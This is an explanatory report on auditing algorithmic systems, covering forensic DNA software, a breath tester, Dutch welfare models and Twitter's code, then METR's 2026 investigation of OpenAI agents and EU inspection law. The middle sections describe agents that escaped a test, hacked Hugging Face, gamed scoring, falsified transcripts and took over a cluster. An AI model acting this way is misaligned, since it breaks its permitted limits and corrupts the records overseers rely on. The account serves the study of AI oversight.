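The lab had used FST in about 1,350 cases. It replaced the program at the start of 2017, before the code became public, and continued to defend FST. Matthews and colleagues found no sign that anyone meant to disadvantage defendants. They blamed careless repairs and a system that gave the lab little reason to disclose them.

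### The Alcotest breath tester

After twenty drivers challenged the Alcotest, a breath tester made by Draeger, New Jersey's highest court examined it first without its source code and then with it. Draeger initially refused to provide the code, so a retired judge heard four months of testimony based largely on black-box tests, in which the device measured samples of known alcohol concentration. In February 2007 he concluded that the device was reliable.

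Draeger then joined the case, and at the end of April the court sent it back so that two independent organisations could evaluate the code. An order in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* limited them to assessing whether two versions of the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. In his second report, delivered in November, the retired judge still considered the device reliable, but the review had uncovered an error that could make a driver's result too high.

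The Alcotest measures the alcohol in each breath sample twice, once with infrared light and once with a fuel cell, which reacts chemically with the alcohol. Drivers normally give two samples, and a third if the first two disagree too much. The device then reports the lowest acceptable reading, truncated to two decimal places. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), the program set aside memory for only four readings, although three samples produce six. The overflow altered the fuel cell's reading for the second sample.

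Suppose a driver's readings are as follows:

| Sample | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.083 | 0.082 |

The first sample is too far from the others to count, so the correct result is 0.079, which the device should report as 0.07. Instead it fails to account for that reading and reports 0.08, the legal limit. The judges estimated that up to 5% of drivers might ordinarily need a third sample, and the error affected only some of those drivers. The device printed all six readings correctly, so courts could recalculate past results.

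The program also contained a correction that Draeger had not disclosed. As fuel cells age, they react more slowly and measure too little alcohol. When a control test showed this, the program raised the fuel cell's reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. If the infrared reading was 0.087 and the fuel cell's was 0.079, the full correction would add 0.002 to the fuel cell's reading and raise the reported result from 0.07 to 0.08. The judges accepted the correction as scientifically sound, but acknowledged that it undercut Draeger's marketing claim that the device used two independent measurements.

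Neither independent reviewer noticed the correction in the code. The court learned of it from Draeger's programmer. Draeger's own expert had reported the memory error, and the programmer admitted making it. They testified because of the order to open the code, and their testimony was at least as useful as the independent reviewers' reading of the code.

A defence expert counted thousands of programming errors, but the judges dismissed most of them as matters of style. They also accepted how the device combined its infrared measurements. It averaged each new one with the running result, so the last counted for half of the total and the one before it for a quarter. This gives most weight to air from deep in the lungs, which best reflects the alcohol in the blood. Draeger had also switched off a feature that shut the device down after a catastrophic error. The court ordered the State to have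 the feature restored, although it found no evidence that switching it off could produce a false result.

The court allowed the device to stay in use under certain conditions. Prosecutors had to recalculate every pending result that had been based on three samples, and the State had to recalibrate the devices every six months instead of once a year. Future software had to print its version number on each report, so that a driver could check whether her test had run on the inspected version.

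The changes to the software were slow. In 2013, lawyers for 20 drivers argued that the State had still not revised it as ordered, but the court again upheld the device (Insurance Journal, *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest*, 2013). A more damaging fault lay outside the source code, so reading the code could not have revealed it. In 2018 the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that the results were unreliable when the thermometer used in calibration could not be traced to national standards.

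### TrueAllele and the terms of inspection

TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, calculates likelihood ratios for DNA mixtures, as FST did. Its results linked Corey Pickett, accused of a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, to a revolver and a ski mask. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code before questioning the prosecution's expert, Cybergenetics co-founder Mark Perlin. Perlin replied that the code was a trade secret and that more than 30 validation studies and publications made reading it unnecessary.

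*State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, describes the terms on which Cybergenetics offered an inspection of its code. An expert could view the code on a computer that the company provided, under supervision and video surveillance, at a time and place of its choosing. The expert could not bring a phone, go online or run the code. Notes had to be handwritten and given to the company. Any breach would automatically cost $1,000,000. The company later dropped its claim to the notes but still required them to be handwritten and kept the $1,000,000 liability. Prosecutors also wanted the defence to take out $3 million of insurance.

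TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. Perlin estimated that reading it at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years. He was arguing against disclosure, but the judges took the estimate as evidence that an inspection limited to reading and handwritten notes would be inadequate. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, an engineer who had earlier reviewed FST's code, wanted to run and test TrueAllele and to consult specialists in biology and statistics.

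In February 2021 the judges ordered access to TrueAllele's code, bug reports and records of changes, under a protective order. They pointed to a model order, used in major patent disputes in California, that lets experts print parts of the code and sets no automatic fine. Eighteen courts had refused similar requests concerning the software, but according to the judges, none had considered whether the code correctly carried out the method.

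Some of the evidence for the ruling was weaker than the opinion suggests. According to its introduction, analysts found errors in STRmix, a competing program, after a court forced the company to reveal its code, but a later passage acknowledges that testing had detected the errors first. STRmix (2021) published its own correction within two weeks. Heimdahl and Matthews (2020), experts for the defence in another TrueAllele case, had argued that flaws in forensic software often went unnoticed until courts had the code reviewed, which was true of FST but not of STRmix.

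The Pickett ruling established a right to inspect TrueAllele's code but made no finding about the code's quality. Cybergenetics' list of rulings, *TrueAllele Source Code*, records that the trial court issued a protective order in March 2021 and that a motion for leave to appeal followed three weeks later.

Other defence experts did examine TrueAllele. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) describes a team that started with pen and paper and later won an electronic copy it could run. One expert who had viewed the code in United States v. Ellis later testified for another defendant, Hunter Anderson. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), the judges said the expert had identified no specific fault in the program. That is modest evidence in its favour. The expert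 had wanted more access than he received, and a protective order still covered what he had seen.

Anderson's lawyers argued that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines. At that rate TrueAllele would have about 1,000 errors, but one cannot tell from this average whether any of them could change a result. The judges upheld the use of TrueAllele without disclosure of its code. The defence had already received far more than New York's lab had offered: the algorithm, a computer running the program, about 27,000 DNA profiles to test it with, and a log of changes to the code.

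The judges also relied on a comparison with five other programs, whose ratios they described as similar to TrueAllele's 11.5 trillion. Perlin's Forensic Magazine article, *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, gives those ratios as about 1,700, 2,300, 111 million, 2.6 trillion and 17.2 trillion. All five point to Anderson, but the largest is ten billion times the smallest.

No outside test can establish which of these numbers is right, because a likelihood ratio depends on the assumptions built into the program and has no true value to compare it with. A breath tester's reading, by contrast, can be compared with a solution of known strength. Tests can still estimate how often a program wrongly links someone to a DNA sample. In a 2014 study of DNA mixtures from real criminal cases, which Perlin conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory, TrueAllele had a false-positive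 rate of 0.005%. The low rate is reassuring about whether Anderson's DNA was on the gun, but it does not show that 11.5 trillion was the right number to give a jury.

### Two Dutch cities

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a trained model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its training data through freedom-of-information requests, so its journalists could run the model themselves. It published the results with WIRED in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city had already suspended the system after outside criticism.

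The reporters changed one characteristic of a person at a time and ran the model again. Being a woman, young, a parent or less fluent in Dutch raised the score. The model had 315 inputs, some of them based on caseworkers' subjective impressions. It registered only whether a written remark existed, so praise and criticism counted the same, which a welfare recipient could hardly have guessed from her score.

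These tests showed what the model did, but not how much of the difference was justified by actual fraud. The city had trained the model on its past investigations, which did not cover a random sample of recipients.

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model that flagged welfare applications for closer examination. It used 15 inputs, left out nationality and gender, and was a type of model whose workings people can read directly. The city gave Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw extensive access, and they published their account in 2025. An early version had wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. Developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap in tests. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model was instead biased against Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers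 at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city abandoned it.

Amsterdam's developers had full access to a simple model and wanted it to be fair, but they discovered a new bias only when they piloted the model on new applicants. Even a thorough inspection before the pilot could have missed this bias, because it depended on who applied.

### An audit that the company paid for

The hiring company pymetrics used online games to assess job applicants. It built a model for each employer from the game results of that employer's successful staff, and tested each model against the 80 percent rule before release. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's source code, documents and data, and concluded that it did what it claimed.

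Critics objected that pymetrics had paid for the audit and that some of its employees were co-authors of the paper. The auditors replied that the payment did not depend on the result and that the company could not veto publication. Those terms reasonably protect against a suppressed finding, but they do not address the choice of what to test. The audit tested whether the models met the company's own standard of fairness for sex and for race, but not whether the games predict job performance or whether the models treated groups defined by both, such as black women, fairly. An applicant rejected by pymetrics could learn from the audit that the company had run its fairness check, but not whether her score was a good reason to reject her.

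### Published code without the model

Twitter published much of the code that recommends posts in March 2023. It withheld the training data, the weights of its neural networks, and the code that dealt with advertising and safety. Readers soon found labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican, or Elon Musk, who owned the company. Twitter said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it then deleted them. Readers could not tell from the published code whether Twitter's statement was true of everything running on its servers.

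Twitter also disclosed how the system combined its predictions about a user's behaviour. In simplified form, part of the score was

0.5 × probability of a like + 13.5 × probability of a reply.

The formula multiplied the probability of a like by 0.5 and the probability of a reply by 13.5. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply would therefore get 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185 points, mostly from the much less likely reply. Outsiders could not have confidently deduced these multipliers from a timeline. But a neural network with unpublished weights produced the probabilities, so nobody could use the formula to find out why a particular post had appeared or disappeared.

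In January 2026, X (formerly Twitter) released code that relies on a transformer to learn what users want and drops most of the hand-written rules. More of the system's behaviour therefore depends on the weights, so reading the code reveals less of it than it did in 2023.

### Which findings needed the code

Several of the faults could have come to light without source code, provided that outsiders had the right records or could run the system.

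| Finding | Could outsiders have found it without the code? |
|---|---|
| FST removed loci | Partly. Recalculating its results would have exposed discrepancies, but not their cause, and the lab refused to share even the working program |
| The Alcotest mishandled third samples | Yes, by checking printed reports that contained all six readings |
| The Alcotest raised fuel cell readings | Unlikely. Even the code reviewers missed it |
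| The Alcotest's calibration was unreliable | Yes. The fault was in the thermometer |
| Rotterdam's model raised scores for women and parents | Yes, with enough queries |
| Rotterdam's model counted praise and criticism alike | Only by testing that particular input |
| Amsterdam's bias changed direction | Yes, from the results of the pilot |
| Twitter weighted replies far above likes | Not with any precision |

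Reading the code was most valuable where it revealed a step that no outsider had thought to test. The best example is FST's removal of loci, because anyone who trusted the published method had no reason to look for it. Running the system was a better way to measure an effect than reading its code.

Getting access usually took longer than the inspection itself. New York's lab refused access for more than five years, and the defence experts reported their main finding within months of the 2016 ruling. The Alcotest review took about six months from the court's order to the second report. In Pickett's case, the trial court postponed oral argument at least seven times while the two sides failed to agree on terms. Huawei's inspectors had access from the start but spent years trying to match the code to the installed software, so access does not guarantee a quick review.

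These cases cannot show how often inspections find faults. Journalists seldom publish investigations that found nothing, and a protective order may prevent experts from reporting a clean result. Readers of the Anderson ruling know about the review in the Ellis case mainly from a footnote. Suppose 10 of 100 inspections find a serious fault, and all 10 become public, but only 5 of the other 90 become public. Two thirds of the published inspections would then report a serious fault, although the true rate is one in ten.

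Providers, by contrast, publicize favourable results. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) counts more than 50 rulings that admitted TrueAllele as reliable, but these rulings were not inspections, and in many of the cases no one outside the company had examined the code when the judges ruled. The favourable pymetrics audit became public partly because the company wanted one to show its customers.

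## On-site investigations at AI companies

When an AI company's systems cause damage, the company usually has the models, the logs and the staff who ran them, so its report is often the only detailed explanation outsiders get. In 2026 some of these companies let outside researchers examine part of the evidence. In one case the researchers and the company published separate reports on the same day, so readers can compare what the researchers found with what the company chose to explain.

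In July 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test of their hacking abilities at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

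### The terms at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who worked under contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. They published their report on 26 August.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

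- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had received;
- what the agents did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- whether they collaborated;
- whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour.

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The researchers could not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records the researchers saw dated from 7 July or later.

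The investigators could not query the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The investigators also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed them to print 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private version contained more than 100. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

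This audit was on-site but hardly white-box. The researchers had records, interviews and queries to the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but METR's description of their access doesn't include weights or internal values. Still, they had more freedom than METR had accepted the year before, when it reviewed OpenAI's safety experiments on another model under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its text for OpenAI's approval (METR, 2025).

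### What the investigators read

The researchers worked mainly from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board the agents had improvised, whose 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its unedited written reasoning. The researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI staff members.

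At first the researchers had far fewer transcripts. OpenAI supplied about 80 that it had selected, then about 200 more. To find out how much was missing, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. For the 15 messages about the attack, they found only three authors. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

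OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The researchers already had some of these. In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them and six more to a particular agent, leaving one untraced. If 5% of all messages had come from agents outside the set, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding one or fewer such messages in a sample of 100. The final set was therefore close to complete for this message board, though the agents had also exchanged a small share of their messages elsewhere.

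About 1,000 of the transcripts arrived only for the last two-day visit, and many were millions of tokens long. To finish them all, each researcher would have had to read about 170 a day. Instead, the researchers used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts for 12 kinds of behaviour, rate the examples and write well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then read selected passages and checked what they could.

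METR warned that the agents doing the analysis made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. These agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis failed to make clear that this was deceptive.

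GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected them. Using another company's model might have reduced the risk of collusion, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes. These risks matter most for METR's counts of motives and behaviours, which depend on the model's classifications, and least for messages and passages that the researchers read themselves.

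### The two reports compared

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a much longer technical report that OpenAI published the same day. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, but OpenAI had read several drafts of METR's report and drew on METR's investigation for its own analysis. The two reports are therefore not fully independent sources on the points where they agree.

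| Question | METR | OpenAI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The internal research model (about 95% of agents) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Mainly the research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Agree |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes. Impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat | Yes. 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones that no OpenAI model had solved | Agree |
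| Did agents try to deceive people? | Rarely, and the examples were weak | Little evidence of it | Agree |
| Why did they attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the scoring worked | To find solutions, and because of mistaken beliefs about the scoring | Partly agree |
| Did they falsify records? | Yes, in at least 96 transcripts | No attempt that OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see | Conflict |
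| Did any agent alert people? | A few considered it, but none did | Not in the summary | METR only |
| How did the behaviour arise? | Outside the agreed questions | Training had rewarded similar behaviour | OpenAI only |
| What happened after 13 July? | Outside the agreed period | Agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI only |

The disagreement over the agents' motives affects what OpenAI should fix. Most of the agents already had a way to work out the correct answers, but kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. Hiding the answers better would therefore remove less of the temptation than if the agents had mainly wanted the answers. METR had GPT-5.6 Sol classify 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scoring program, and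 about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully, so they support its view only weakly.

METR also described agents that pressed other agents to give up their chance of passing the test and run risky experiments for the group. OpenAI's summary mentions that the agents divided up the work, but not that some sacrificed their results under pressure.

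OpenAI disclosed several embarrassing facts that METR had no permission to investigate. A team at the company had noticed agents using a message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the alert to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop the test. Publishing this counts in OpenAI's favour, but the company also stated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running. METR could not confirm this claim or the explanation that training had rewarded cheating, because both fell outside its agreed questions.

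Both reports leave some questions unanswered. METR never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also could not test whether the main model would have done something worse in other circumstances, and nobody can run that test while the model is deactivated.

### Falsified transcripts

A transcript should show each command an agent ran and the computer's reply, but the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. In one falsified entry, an agent appears to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows the reply "SPOOFTEST" and no pause. The agents falsified entries to be able to hide their cheating from the scoring program, which they expected to read the transcripts.

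The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had set up the message board. All the falsified entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise. METR argued that if agents had falsified their records on a larger scale, some half-successful attempts should also have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but the search found only obvious forgeries, so it cannot rule out more skilful ones. METR found no sign that agents had disguised their written reasoning, and some agents openly described the falsification there.

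The conflict with OpenAI's report may be partly due to wording. OpenAI may have meant that no agent managed to delete or rewrite earlier entries, and METR found no successful attempt at that either. OpenAI's monitors may also read a different record from the one METR received. METR's researchers had not seen OpenAI's statement, so their report does not address the conflict.

These transcripts give auditors a new reason to distrust logs. A published commitment would expose a lender that rewrote its records after a decision, but the agents falsified entries as the system recorded them, so a commitment would only have preserved the false version. An auditor who drew 20 of these transcripts at random would have had a nearly 80% chance of including at least one with a false entry, but might not have recognised the entry as false.

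As with a lender's log, the auditor needs an independent record to compare against, such as Hugging Face's own server logs. The message board partly served this purpose, but by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained control of the cluster that held the board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered it. In October 2026, METR urged companies to treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical to security. This danger is specific to systems that can act on the computers that record them, since a conventional credit model only returns a score and cannot interfere with its own log.

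### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected that OpenAI had chosen the questions, dates and data for METR's investigation of the company. Platformer pointed out that the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster fell outside METR's scope and that OpenAI itself wrote very little about it. Critics also argued that OpenAI could refuse to invite METR again if it disliked the report, which gave METR a reason to be gentle even where OpenAI redacted nothing. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected trade secrets as an excuse for limiting access. She argued that nuclear and aircraft companies also have intellectual property to protect, yet inspectors still get access to their systems.

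The investigation also fell short of METR's own standard. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed in July that investigators be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, METR got the interviews and nearly complete transcripts but could not run the main model or search the training data.

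METR answered part of this criticism in the report. It acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It said these concerns had influenced how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, but it stood by its conclusions. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the text notes it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise an excellent precedent.

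OpenAI's summary calls the investigation independent. The company gave practical reasons for some of the limits. It said it redacted details to protect intellectual property, and it told METR in early August that assembling all the data the researchers wanted would take substantial extra time.

METR's reply is fairly convincing about the facts it reported, because METR had the raw transcripts and could tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important, but it does not answer the objection about scope. The return visits support both sides. OpenAI did not have to allow them, and METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the report would have left out one of its most important findings.

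Soon after the reports appeared, two people with no access to OpenAI uncovered a related incident by searching the open web. According to The Next Web, in late August they found more than 15,000 edits on a German-language wiki for programmers, which OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. The edits dated from May, before the period OpenAI had set for METR. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks but confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). An invited investigator may therefore describe one week accurately and still leave readers unaware of a similar incident two months earlier.

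### The Frontier Risk Report

Before the break-in, METR had examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. The report covers the risk that agents might intentionally cause harm inside an AI company. METR divided the question into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance).

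METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR wanted to publish. The public report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments, inventing results or hiding what they had done. The count shows that the problem was not confined to one company's test, but it does not measure how often agents misbehave.

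The Frontier Risk Report drew on broader access than the August investigation in one important respect, because METR could run its own tests on the companies' internal models. But in both cases the companies decided what confidential evidence the public would see, so readers cannot treat the absence of a finding about a company as a good sign. METR staff have also tested the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found new weaknesses at both companies.

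### Evaluators embedded in companies

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company for an extended period, with access similar to that of its employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual practice of testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk also depends on the company's controls, which a test of the model alone does not cover. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did.

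The Hugging Face incident supports this argument, because OpenAI did not intend to release the main model, so a pre-release test would never have covered it. However, Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator. Access alone would not have been enough, because OpenAI's own employees saw the message board in May and did not stop the agents. An embedded evaluator would also have needed to grasp the board's importance and persuade somebody to act.

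Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had brought six METR employees into its offices. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes their access to internal systems as equivalent to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic supplied equipment and workspace but can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, commented that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. Tests are difficult to repeat when only one group of evaluators has been given access.

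Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. The companies worried that findings might expose trade secrets. That concern has some basis, because an evaluator with an employee's access will see details that competitors would value. But a company with a veto over findings could also suppress an embarrassing one without readers knowing.

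METR's August report suggests a compromise. OpenAI redacted details such as the size of the agents' computing budgets, but METR could still tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions. An agreement could let the company redact specific technical details while guaranteeing the evaluator's right to say publicly that something important is missing. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator's judgement of what is important.

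*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a grave danger. Those ties might lead evaluators to exaggerate risks, but they also depend on companies for access, which might lead them to play risks down. For METR, access is probably a bigger problem than money. The $400,000 in credits from OpenAI is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR raised in the six months to August 2026, but no donor can give it access to OpenAI's models.

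Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed first-phase agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not give them the access Altman had promised.

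## What laws and access agreements let auditors see

METR examined OpenAI by invitation, on terms that OpenAI set. EU law, by contrast, gives people affected by an automated decision the right to demand an explanation, and it lets public authorities demand to see the system that made the decision.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what that phrase requires, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after the agency's automated assessment found the customer's credit standing insufficient.

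An explanation of an automated credit assessment must enable the customer to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on its judgment. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* notes that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that companies could tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

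The lender with the postcode flag would then have to tell its applicant about the flag as well as her short employment. But it would not have to send her the formula, even though an expert would need it to check whether the letter met the Court's standard.

Companies often object that their logic is a trade secret. Austrian law used to generally deny access that would endanger such a secret, but the European Court of Justice rejected this rule, as datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* explains. A company that claims secrecy must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

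The right to an explanation can therefore let an outside authority or court see a provider's logic, but this still falls well short of an audit. The authority or court has to decide how much of the logic to disclose. It does not have to decide whether the logic it received produced the refusal, so a lender could submit its formula and leave out a flag that contributed to the decision.

The GDPR right covers only decisions in which people play no real part. In 2023 the Court extended it to credit scores that a lender relies on heavily. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk AI system, which includes most systems that score individuals' credit. The person affected can ask whoever used the system to explain its role and the main elements of the decision.

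Article 86 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but hardly anyone can rely on it yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, postponed the rules that define the high-risk systems Article 86 covers to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps its current formula might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86.

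The GDPR right may change too. In October 2026, EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on a set of amendments. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that argues the Commission's original proposal would weaken the data rights of every worker in the EU. Uber drivers have used GDPR access requests to defend their rights at work. The institute has a side in this dispute, but such requests are one of the few ways people outside a company can collect and compare records.

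### Powers to inspect

The GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, all contain inspection powers. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act.

| Provision | Who may inspect | What they may see | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Personal data, premises and equipment | Applies |
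| DSA, Article 37 | An auditor hired by the platform | Relevant data and premises | Applies to the largest platforms and search engines |
| DSA, Article 40 | Regulators and approved researchers | Data; regulators can also demand explanations of algorithms | Applies to the largest platforms and search engines |
| DSA, Articles 69 and 72 | The Commission | Premises, databases and algorithms | Applies to the largest platforms and search engines |
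| AI Act, Article 74 | National authorities | Documents and training data; source code as a last resort | Of little use before December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 75a | The AI Office | Records, AI systems and premises in the EU | Applies to certain AI systems |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and its experts | General-purpose models, including code and weights | Applies |

The GDPR power is the most useful one today for the refused applicant. A data protection authority can enter the lender's premises and get access to the equipment that processes her data, which is enough for an on-site audit. She can complain to the authority, but she can't make it send inspectors.

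The DSA gives outsiders regular access, but only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each must undergo an independent audit every year. The audit tests whether a platform meets its legal duties in general, so a user can't learn from it why the platform hid her post. Approved researchers can also obtain data to study risks to society, although a platform may ask the regulator to amend a request that threatens its security or trade secrets.

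In January 2025 the Commission used its DSA powers to tell X to hand over internal documents about its recommendation system and to ask for access to some of its commercial interfaces. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million under the same law, partly because the company had not given researchers proper access to public data.

Under Article 74 of the AI Act, national authorities can demand the documents and training data behind a high-risk system. They can also see the source code if they make a reasoned request, but only if they need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and have exhausted tests based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. The requirements for credit scoring and similar uses do not apply until December 2027, so an authority can hardly show before then that it needs the code to judge whether such a system meets them.

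This order of steps protects trade secrets where ordinary tests are enough, but it works badly for faults that nobody suspects. For example, an authority that trusted the published papers on New York's DNA program would have had no grounds to request the code that contradicted them. Article 74 also mentions source code but not weights, so an authority inspecting a neural network would have to use more general powers to get the weights.

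The 2026 amendments added Article 75a, which covers AI systems built into the largest platforms and most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect these systems on site or remotely, copy records, question staff, order a company to explain its system and appoint outside auditors. A company that resists risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But officials may enter only premises in the EU, so if an American company kept its model on American servers, the AI Office would have to order remote access.

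Article 92 allows the deepest access, but only to general-purpose models such as large language models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lists what the European Commission may request: source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. This access may match or exceed that of the provider's own employees.

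The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Like an oblivious audit, this makes it harder for a provider to learn the questions and prepare answers. But the provider then has no record to check if it later suspects somebody copied its weights.

### How the Commission has used the AI Act

The Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information to the makers of general-purpose models on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organisations.

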